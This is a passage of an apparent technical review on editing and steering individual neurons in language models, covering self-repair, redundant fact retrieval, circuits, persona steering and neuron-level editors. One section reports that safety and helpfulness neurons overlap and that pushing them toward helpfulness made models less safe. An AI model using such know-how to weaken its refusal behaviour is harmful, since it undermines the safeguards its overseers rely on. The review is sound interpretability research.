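| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.85 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 30 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 35 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 50 |

Removing one neuron doesn't change the answer, but removing seven does. If later layers make up for half of each loss, the model still gives the right answer with all ten removed.

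Scoring neurons one at a time also understates their combined effect. If only two answers are possible, a lead of 2.0 gives the right one a probability of 0.88. Removing any one neuron lowers this by about 0.035, which is that neuron's attribution score. The ten scores add up to 0.35, but removing all ten neurons, with no repair, lowers the probability by 0.61.

The damage to other facts depends on how many of those facts the removed neurons share. If the seven neurons help with 35 different facts, each fact loses only 0.3, and one with a lead of 2.0 would keep its answer. If all seven help with the same five facts, each fact loses 2.1, and its answer probably changes too. Counting the disturbed facts is therefore of little use without knowing the size of each fact's lead.

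Rewriting a neuron can change the output more than removing it. Changing one neuron's contribution from 0.3 to −1.8 brings the old answer's lead to −0.1, which is enough to flip the answer. If later layers undo half of the change, the contribution has to fall to −3.9. The larger effect of rewriting helps explain the high success rates of ROME and of Pan and colleagues' editor. But the other nine neurons still support the old answer, which can return on any prompt where the rewritten neuron doesn't fire. The rewrite may also shift the five other facts the neuron contributes to by up to 4.2, far more than any of them would lose if the neuron were removed.

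Some results from real models resemble this example. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. Switching off one relation's neurons also sometimes improved recall for another relation, so side effects can be helpful. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, several of which carry the same fact. This is redundancy, a stronger condition than distribution. No neuron in the example could support the answer alone, whereas a redundant fact has at least one spare neuron or group that can support the answer without the others.

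A fact that many units share can also degrade in ways that a test of single facts misses. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted random parts of a separate memory that the models used. After they deleted a quarter of the memory's parameters, the models still recalled 99.7% of single facts, but their accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell from 81% to 52%. With half of the parameters deleted, the models recalled 79% of single facts and answered only 2% of the combined questions.

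### Later layers can make up for a loss

The column for restored losses represents self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts.

In one study, researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let every later layer respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information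 they need.

To see why, they removed one attention block at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later block. In their main example, removing the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late MLP blocks also contributed to the repair, through a different mechanism. In the intact model, these blocks often lower the score of the leading answer, but they lower it less when an attention block that supports the answer is missing. Together, the two mechanisms restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where they were strongest. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a layer still had some effect.

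At that rate, removing all ten neurons in the example would leave a lead of 1.1. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention blocks and measured the top answer's score rather than its lead over a rival, so an editor can't use their figure to predict how much of a change to a few MLP neurons will remain.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied smaller parts of models on a wider range of text. They removed single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers.

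The amount of self-repair varied so much that no fixed rate describes it. For the same head, it could be almost complete on one token and absent on another, and sometimes the right word's score ended up higher than before the head was removed. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of removal. A column that restores exactly half of every loss is therefore a simplification, and an editor who measures self-repair on one prompt can't assume it will be the same on the next.

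Part of the repair comes from a step that has nothing to do with facts. Before a transformer scores the words, it divides the final residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the right word's score as

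change = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets almost two-fifths of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair.

However, rescaling can't keep the right answer in first place, because it multiplies every word's score by the same factor. Removing seven of the ten neurons leaves the right answer trailing by 0.1, and a 2% increase in every score widens that gap to 0.102. Some of what researchers measure as self-repair therefore makes the damage look smaller without making the right answer any more likely to stay first. Only changes in what later heads and neurons add can help it stay there.

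Rushing and Nanda traced part of this other repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is missing. An editor could switch off these neurons as well, but the sets differ between prompts, so each kind of prompt would need a new list.

It is unclear why training would produce self-repair, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. Earlier researchers had suggested dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so favors networks with backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They conjecture that training may sometimes damage parts of the network by accident, which would have a similar effect.

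### Layers also correct each other in normal use

Later layers may weaken an edit even if it covers every relevant neuron. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposites. If layers only added to each other's output, the similarity should be zero or positive.

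The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. If the two contributions are equally large, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would rarely have a cosine similarity more than 0.03 from zero. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and it developed during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training but did by 21%.

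The correction also depends on the previous layer's contribution. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of that contribution, the correction changed roughly in proportion. They found that the next layer completely cancels some directions and reinforces a smaller group. They interpret this as layers adding candidate content and later layers removing what doesn't fit.

For an editor, this means two output vectors of the same length can have very different effects, since one may disappear a layer later while the other grows. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why people who steer models often have to turn features up to extreme values. This is plausible, but they measured the output of whole layers, and a single neuron's contribution could last longer or fade sooner than the average.

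### Several routes to the same fact

Besides studying how a model repairs itself after damage, researchers can look for spare routes directly by forcing information through only some layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, did this for 2,000 facts in Llama 3.1 8B and another 2,000 in Qwen3 8B.

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The method first finds where the vector for "Angela Merkel" contains enough information for the model to give this answer. The researchers freeze the vector at different layers, so that all later layers use the same version, and check whether the model still answers "German". In this example, the earliest layer at which it does is layer 9.

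They then test which of the earlier layers are necessary. They pass Merkel's vector directly to a later layer, and give the skipped layers the vector for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. They make the largest successful jump each time, which leaves a short list of layers that is enough to produce the answer.

The lists had about six steps on average in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the word vector at the start. One-third of the lists in Llama and almost four-fifths in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different list for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 instead of layer 5 in Llama. For about a third of the facts, they could join the beginning of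 one list to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

Hochman and colleagues think this explains why causal tracing poorly predicts where edits will work. An edit can succeed by changing a layer that performs a necessary step in processing the subject, whether or not that layer stores the fact. The same reasoning suggests that edits that only block a step can fail, because the model may reach the same answer by another route.

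A model might not take the other route by itself. Hochman and colleagues forced it to, and they say the deeper routes may be leftovers from training that play no part in ordinary use. The depth of these routes also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier version of Merkel's vector instead of Bill Gates's, the alternative routes in Llama ended around layer 18. But their search probably misses some routes, because it tries only the largest jump at each step.

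The question can also determine whether the model recalls a fact at all. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes answer reasoning questions by taking shortcuts instead of recalling the facts involved. Editing the neurons used for recall would have little effect on an answer the model reaches by a shortcut.

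### When one neuron is enough

There is also evidence that single neurons can have large effects on recall. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, neurons in early layers that each respond to one person, place or other named thing. They respond to the name in several languages, and to acronyms and misspellings. Suppressing one of these neurons made the model unable to recall facts about that entity. Activating one was often enough to make the model recall facts as if the entity's name were in the prompt.

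This finding is compatible with distributed facts, because a fact spread over many neurons can still depend on a single earlier one. If all ten neurons in the ten-neuron example fire only after one earlier neuron has identified the subject as Ireland, switching off that earlier neuron removes all ten contributions.

But an entity cell is the wrong place to change one fact. Suppressing Ireland's cell to make a model forget the country's capital would also make it forget the country's language, currency and neighbours. Suppression is more useful for making a model forget everything about a particular person, but the researchers found such cells for a substantial subset of entities, not all of them. Suppressing a cell also leaves any later neurons that hold the facts unchanged, so someone might still reach those facts by other means.

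### When the neurons depend on the question

Many facts may have no fixed set of neurons to edit. Chen and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact often lead to different knowledge neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were classified as lacking a stable set by all three attribution methods they tried.

They propose an alternative called query localization, in which neurons are associated with a particular way of asking for the fact, and the attention blocks select which neurons to use. For example, two wordings of a question about China's capital might each activate a set of neurons that is nearly inactive for the other wording, even though both lead to "Beijing".

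An editor could find the neurons for every wording and change them all. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the neurons' output vectors to zero. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B.

| Facts | Neurons zeroed | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Score on unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stable set | For one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
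| With a stable set | For all wordings | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Without a stable set | For one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Without a stable set | For all wordings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For facts without a stable set of neurons, the narrow edit does little harm but almost never carries over to other wordings. The broad edit carries over ten times as often but still fails on most other wordings. It also doubles the model's perplexity and cuts the score on unrelated questions to 50%.

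Some of the broad edit's success may come from damage rather than real erasure, because a badly damaged model will also fail to give the old answer. The experiments that replaced facts are less open to this problem, since a damaged model is unlikely to produce a chosen new answer by accident. In those experiments, editing the neurons for all wordings raised success on other wordings from 8% to 33%, so the additional neurons do seem to give an editor some influence over the other wordings. However, the edit still raised perplexity by 93%.

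If query localization is right, the filter that Dai and colleagues used discards many of the neurons that produce the answer. To solve this problem, Chen and colleagues designed a different editing method that uses the consistency between wordings. It beat two baselines at erasing facts in Llama 3 by a modest 8% and 9%.

### Does it help to know what each neuron does?

If all ten neurons in the example have short, accurate descriptions, the editor can find them faster and knows which other facts to test afterwards. The descriptions could also show which of the 120 possible sets of seven neurons would disturb the facts that matter least. Even with these descriptions, the editor still has to remove seven neurons.

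A reader could not tell from the ten descriptions that later layers restore half of each loss. The neurons that do the repair may be especially hard to describe. McGrath and colleagues point out that the MLP blocks that push down the leading answer respond to the model's own calculations and may have no clear meaning in terms of the text.

In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons that carry content seem to be the hardest to interpret. Balogh could name the functions of 27 neurons, which control how the layer processes a token. He classed about 3,040 others as entangled and thinks they hold knowledge in distributed form. If this were typical, the neurons that someone editing facts most needs to understand would be the hardest to describe. But this finding comes from one layer of an old model, and Tigges and colleagues had much more success describing neurons in a recent model.

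Readable neurons also become less useful as an edit changes more of them. A person can check seven neuron descriptions before approving an edit, but with several hundred, they would need a summary and would have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

### What better search could and couldn't solve

Some of these difficulties come from the methods for finding neurons. Attribution scores neurons separately, so it can underrate members of a large group. Different methods also give different results. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* examined how models retrieve information about network infrastructure and found that an intervention and a ranking by correlation identified the same neuron in only one of five models. The large sets that Chen and colleagues edited probably included neurons that had little to do with the fact, and a better method might have excluded them.

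An editor with perfect knowledge of the network would know which neurons matter for each wording and how every later layer would respond to a change. The editor could then predict self-repair and make the change larger to allow for it, but the neurons would still have just as many functions.

The arithmetic of a single layer shows what would remain. If an editor adds δᵢ to the output vector of neuron i, the layer's output on a given prompt changes by

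a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the edited neurons' activations on that prompt. The editor wants this sum to equal a chosen vector on the target prompt and zero on the prompts to protect. This is possible only if the target's list of activations is not a weighted sum of the protected prompts' lists. With seven neurons, each list has seven numbers, so the editor can protect at most six prompts whose lists are independent of each other. With all 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 Small layer, the limit is 3,071.

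As with the two neurons for cats and cars, editing more neurons can therefore cause fewer side effects if the editor chooses the changes together. Removing neurons suggests the opposite, because each additional neuron removed puts more facts at risk. Keeping an edit short enough to read may therefore make it harder to keep its effects narrow. In practice, the limit is looser because an editor can tolerate small changes on protected prompts. But if two prompts produce the same activations throughout a layer, no change to that layer's output vectors can alter the layer's output for only one of them, and the editor has to look for a layer where the activations differ.

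There is little direct evidence on how much knowing exactly which weights to edit would help. In the closest test, Boglioni and colleagues knew the right weights in advance, and restricting the edit to them made the removal last longer for email addresses but not for numerical details.

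## Can editing a few neurons change a model's behaviour predictably?

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to that fact. Changing behaviour may be easier, because the editor often wants only a shift in one direction, such as fewer repetitive answers, rather than one particular new word.

An edit is predictable if someone can say beforehand which outputs will change, in which direction and by roughly how much, and what will stay the same. It is easier to find a neuron description that fits the result after the edit, but that fit gives an editor little reason to trust the description for the next edit.

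### The neurons behind "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small sets of connected components that account for a behaviour on a given task. Their main task, described in the first section, required Llama 3.1 8B to choose the right verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to search for neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

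They measured the right verb's lead, m, which is its score minus the score of the wrong form. One test keeps the neurons in the circuit and sets all the others to their averages. A second test does the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping the rest. Both use the same formula:

score = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m_kept is the lead with only some neurons kept, m_all is the lead in the intact model, and m_none is the lead with every neuron set to its average. Suppose m_all is 4.0 and m_none is 0.4. If keeping only the circuit's neurons gives a lead of 3.8, the circuit's "faithfulness" is 3.4/3.6, or 0.94, where 1 is perfect. If keeping only the other neurons gives a lead of 0.6, the circuit's "completeness" is 0.2/3.6, or 0.06, where 0 is the best score.

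Besides picking from the hidden neurons, which gave much smaller circuits than the block's output, Arora and colleagues changed how they score neurons. Integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons, took ten backward passes through the network in their set-up and gave circuits somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features. Their replacement, RelP, takes one pass. It gives each neuron the score

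(a − a′) × G

where a is the neuron's activation on the sentence and a′ is its activation on the paired sentence. G is the gradient of m with respect to the activation, calculated in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats certain curved steps as straight lines that give the right output for the current sentence.

SiLU multiplies its input, z, by a multiplier that depends on z. When z is 2, the multiplier is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by z gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP freezes the multiplier at 0.881, so the gradient is 0.881 and multiplying it by z gives exactly 1.76. When the model multiplies two varying numbers together, RelP halves the gradient. For 3 × 2, this assigns 3 to each factor, which adds up to the output of 6, whereas the unhalved gradient would assign 6 to each, for a total of 12.

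Using RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect scores on both tests with about 200 neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so this is about one in 2,300. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because they count a neuron separately at each word position.

This result supports only limited predictions. The researchers chose the neurons on one set of sentences and showed that the same neurons carried the behaviour on another, but the new sentences followed the same templates. The test didn't require them to explain what any of the 200 neurons did. The result shows which neurons to edit to disrupt verb agreement, but not what else the edit would damage, because the measure compares only two verb forms.

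Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They call for better ways to group neurons and to describe both neurons and groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

They tested what individual neurons do in a smaller case, asking the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and co-authors had studied the same question in a different model in 2025, using learned features instead of neurons.

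Arora and colleagues added up the scores of the model's five most likely next words and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, which left 257 for the Dallas question. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories in the earlier study.

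| Group | Neurons | Details from the descriptions | Did steering the group change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | One mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | None listed | Yes |
| State | 6 | Includes an English-specific neuron, a multilingual one and one for statehood | No |
| Capital | 6 | Includes one for Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" | Yes |
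| Say Austin | 3 | Includes one for words ending in "un" | Yes |

Steering a group meant multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five groups, this changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

This is more than an explanation after the fact because the labels implied results that might not have happened. For the state group, the expected change in the top answer didn't happen. But the labels predicted only the direction of each change. The researchers chose how strongly to edit each group by selecting a multiplier for its activations between −4 and 4, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the strength needed.

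The selection by hand also limits what the case can show. The 23 neurons are about 9% of those the search found, and they were chosen because their descriptions were easy to connect to the question. The other 234 also had high attribution scores, so an editor who relied on the diagram of six groups would leave out most of the neurons that the method identified as important.

Even the chosen neurons don't always closely match their group's name. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group is mainly for Houston, so suppressing the group could well affect questions about Houston. Testing a single question about Dallas would not reveal this.

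Arora and colleagues then tested one neuron on 50 questions of the same kind. This neuron, in layer 23, had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. Its automated description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They multiplied its normal activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. In most examples, steering this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

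That is a large effect for one neuron. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons in the study by Shilov and colleagues did almost no damage. The difference may come from how close the top words' scores are. If the model has already computed "Texas" as a step towards "Austin", both words could have high scores, and a small drop in the scores of capitals would be enough to make "Texas" the top prediction.

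Someone who read the group's label could have predicted that the model would stop giving capitals, but not whether "Texas" or "Dallas" would replace "Austin". Arora and colleagues take the switch to the state as evidence that the model has a separate step for getting from a state to its capital. This interpretation came after the result, but it is a good one because the same two-step account had already predicted most of the group results. The description also doesn't show which questions would keep the same answer after the neuron is edited.

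### Choosing a neuron before trying it

Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons based on descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Detection depends on a neuron's input weights, because the neuron has to fire on the right text, while steering depends on the output vector it adds. Steering can therefore work even when the neuron would not have fired. In the toy model from the first section, the Dublin neuron adds (0.2, 0.8) only on prompts that make it fire, but an editor can add the same vector on any prompt. The edit then loses the selectivity that the input weights provided, so the editor has to decide when to apply it.

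Even for detection, the chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text. The steering result is good evidence that the effects can be predicted, because the neurons were chosen using what was already known about them, without labelled examples of the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary neuron-level edits, where the neuron's own activation determines how much of the vector reaches the residual stream.

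A neuron edit that works about as well as a trained steering vector may still work less well than prompting, which means telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion weights, on a benchmark called AxBench. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of methods that included sparse autoencoders and steering vectors trained on labelled examples. Editing a neuron does, however, take much less preparation than training a vector.

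A description may also leave an editor with several neurons that look equally suitable. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, propose looking at what later parts of the model do with a feature. Their work is preliminary and concerns learned features, but the idea makes sense for neurons too, because two neurons can fire on the same topic while later layers use only one of them to choose the next word.

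An editor can also start with the desired effect and construct a change to produce it. In autumn 2026, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Their prompt mentioned that the model might be getting stuck in loops, and Astra read some of its answers and confirmed that looping was a serious problem. Astra then wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction that separated the two, and changed the MLP output weights at selected places. The small model became significantly better at mathematics.

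ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, a post by four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, works out what this edit does. If h is the list of a layer's activations and d is the direction that Astra found, the edit changes the layer's output by

(s · h) × d

The vector s determines how strongly the layer pushes along d in a given context. The edit therefore acts as a form of activation steering, although it changes the stored weights. Training s while leaving d fixed improved the result further.

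Astra first identified a fault, then chose a direction that should affect it, and got the improvement it was looking for. But this isn't an edit to a few neurons, because the formula adds a multiple of d to the output vector of every neuron with a non-zero entry in s, which may be the whole layer. The case supports predictable edits in general more than it supports small ones.

### A push for every neuron in the model

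Most studies of steering begin with neurons that seem promising. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, instead reports how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons is pushed up and then down, one at a time. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus," instead of its usual answer that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud.

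In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Since there were two replies per neuron, the personas came from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons, or 3.9% to 7.7% of all the neurons tested.

These were very strong pushes. If v is a neuron's output vector and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, the experiment adds

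± α × r × v / |v|

Dividing by |v|, the length of the output vector, gives every added vector the same length within a layer, however strong or weak the neuron normally is. The first attempt uses an α of 1.25, which makes the added vector longer than the residual stream typically is at that point. If the two vectors are at right angles and the residual stream has its typical length, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the neuron's direction and 0.62 with the original state, so most of what the next layer receives comes from the added vector.

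If the reply was incoherent, the experimenters tried again with an α of 1, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. They collected 1,891,603 replies: one for each neuron and direction, plus 1,006,867 from retries. Each case had at most three retries, so at least 38% of the first pushes must have produced an incoherent reply. This rule also biases the results towards strange answers, because the experimenters never tried a weaker push once they had a coherent reply.

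The 3.9% figure is therefore the share of very large pushes that gave the model a new identity on a single prompt. It doesn't measure how often small edits would do so. According to the website, a neuron may also have a different effect on other prompts. A neuron that makes the model call itself a virus in answer to "Who are you?" might have no visible effect on a recipe request, or might turn the recipe into something about disease.

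The replies also depend on details unrelated to the neuron. Under strong pushes, about a third of them changed when the experimenters changed only which prompts ran together in a batch. Clear personas were more stable. Of 580 rerun in three batch arrangements, 536 (92%) reappeared. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories, and no person has checked its labels.

The experiment involved pushing every neuron and recording the effects in a library, without predicting them first. Someone could now use the library to test predictions by hiding the replies, giving a reader each neuron's description, and asking whether the model would adopt a persona and, if so, which one. Without such a test, someone who has seen the reply produced by pushing the virus neuron, and then learns that the neuron fires on text about disease, can easily feel that the reply was predictable.

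In a follow-up, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen applied the method to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and got personas such as a water-hen and "Rebellion personified". In a larger search, which included 813 pairs of neurons, an AI agent selected 42 new examples for being surprising, specific and readable. Breen notes that his samples can't establish how common such replies are. The selected examples are also a poor guide to how predictable the effects are, because an effect that closely matched its neuron's description would have been less likely to be chosen.

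### When a stronger push does something else

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in its internal vectors, so a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. If this is right, a larger edit in the same direction should do more of what a small one does.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to the hypothesis. He trained a single steering vector that steers a model for a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors in which each vector steers for its own task but their sum steers for an unrelated one.

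As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose two neurons in a later layer respond to a push of strength t. The first adds ReLU(t − 1) to answer A's score, and the second adds ReLU(4t − 12) to answer B's.

| Strength of the push | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |

If nothing else favours either answer, a push of 2 or 3 favours A and a push of 5 favours B. Someone who had tested only the smaller pushes would predict the wrong answer at 5. The second kind of counterexample could be explained by a neuron that switches on only when the combined push exceeds 1.5, since a single push of 1 would have no effect on it but two together would switch it on.

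Hewitt found his vectors by optimization, so they show what is possible, not how often it happens. He accepts that adding vectors often steers models well. A neuron's output vector may also have more predictable effects than a vector trained to have four, because later layers learned to work with that neuron during training. But they learned this only at the neuron's normal strengths, and an added vector with the same norm as the residual stream is probably well outside that range for most neurons.

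For this reason, a prediction about an edit should include the edit's strength. The Dallas experiment would have been a stricter test if the researchers had fixed the multiplier for each group on one set of questions and used it on new ones. Their test of the single neuron comes closer, because it applied the same series of strengths to all 50 questions. Hewitt advises researchers to expect a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and to put their effort into evaluating the results.

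### Side effects of shared neurons

Even an edit with the right strength can disturb other behaviours that use the same neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looked for neurons responsible for safe behaviour, such as declining harmful requests, and for neurons responsible for helpfulness. The two sets overlapped considerably, while the neurons for other abilities such as reasoning were different. Activating the shared neurons in the way that suits helpfulness made the models less safe, and vice versa.

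The study concludes that the two behaviours need different activations from the same neurons, and that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can come with safety training. Suppose a shared neuron works best at an activation of 3 when the model should decline a request and at 1 when it should help. Holding it at 3 on every prompt would improve refusals but make the model less helpful, and holding it at 2 would be a compromise. An edit that raised the activation only on harmful requests could avoid the conflict, but it would need a way to detect those requests first.

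The shared neurons may help with that. The researchers built a detector that reads the safety neurons' activations before the model writes anything and predicts whether its response will contain harmful content. They report that it is effective. Like the neurons Shone and Dunlap used for detection, these neurons can be useful to observe even if no one edits them.

Researchers explained the alignment tax only after people had noticed it, but the same kind of comparison could warn of side effects before a new edit is made. Someone planning an edit can list the neurons that matter for the behaviour they want to change, make another list for each behaviour they want to protect, and look for overlap. A large overlap is a reason to expect side effects, but a small one does not rule them out, because the edit can still affect a protected behaviour through later layers and nobody can make a list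 for every behaviour.

Safety behaviour also seems to involve far more neurons than the capital or "an" examples do. The method in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* consistently marked about 5% of the neurons in each of several models. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 23,000 neurons. An editor could not read that many descriptions one by one, and changing all of those neurons would not be editing a few.

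Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider direct neuron edits unreliable because one neuron can respond to language, topic and style at once. To make Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default, they instead used learned features, which they call "language neurons" although they are units of a second model. They chose the features by changing each one slightly and measuring whether the model's first three words became more likely to be in the target language. They report that the model then did better in Hindi and Spanish on translation, question answering, inference and summarization.

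Their selection method could also be used on neurons. It requires a candidate to have the intended effect in a small test before the full edit, and it measures the effect at several strengths. This makes the final result more predictable, although small edits can't rule out the changes of direction that Hewitt found with larger ones. Their objection to neurons is weaker because it relies on superposition, and measurements published in November 2026 suggest that neurons mix unrelated roles less often than researchers had assumed.

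Saha and colleagues also warn that a small edit isn't necessarily safe. They cite research from 2024 on "superweights", a tiny number of unusually influential weights whose removal can ruin a model's output. Before rewriting a neuron, an editor can switch it off and run the model on ordinary text unrelated to the intended change. If the model's predictions become much worse, the neuron is a bad place for the edit, even if its description fits well.

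## Do neuron-level edits hold up under rewording, inference and repetition?

Pan and colleagues' neuron-level editor succeeded on nearly every edited prompt, but repeating the edited prompt is the easiest test. A useful correction must also work when the question is rephrased, be consistent with the model's other answers, and persist after thousands of later corrections. Neuron-level editors have done better than layer-level ones such as ROME at preserving other facts about the same subject, and some hold up over longer sequences of edits, but they are hardly better at updating facts that should follow from an edit.

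### How three recent editors choose their neurons

Pan and colleagues call their method FiNE, for fine-grained neuron-level editing. Yang, Pan and colleagues, in *FiNE*, extend it to newer models and to safety. FiNE ranks neurons by their direct contribution to each token of the old answer, leaving out the last few layers, and keeps about 20 per fact. It then adjusts their output vectors to make this total as small as possible:

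L_edit + α L_drift + β L_repeat

L_edit falls as the new answer becomes more likely. L_drift measures how far the model's predictions for the words of the prompt have moved. L_repeat is high if the model would immediately repeat the new answer after giving it. α and β set the balance between these terms. In GPT-J, one edit changes about 79,000 weights, compared with 67 million for ROME and 400 million for MEMIT.

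*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents NSE, an editor designed for long sequences of edits. In each layer it edits, NSE ranks neurons by their absolute activation on the subject's last token and keeps the smallest set that makes up a fixed share of the total. With activations of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a share of 70%, it would keep the first two. This rule is crude because a strongly active neuron may have little to do with the fact, and Jiang and colleagues list it as a limitation.

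NSE also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on which neurons it edits. It uses the model's original weights to compute what a layer should output for each new fact, so errors from earlier edits don't distort the target outputs for later ones. Because of this safeguard, NSE's results can't show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, built NMKE (neuron-specific masked knowledge editing). It amplifies each neuron's contribution and records how much the log probability of the target answer rises on each prompt in a batch. Some neurons help on many prompts, while others matter a great deal on one. With invented scores for three neurons, the calculation looks like this:

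| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompts with a positive score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

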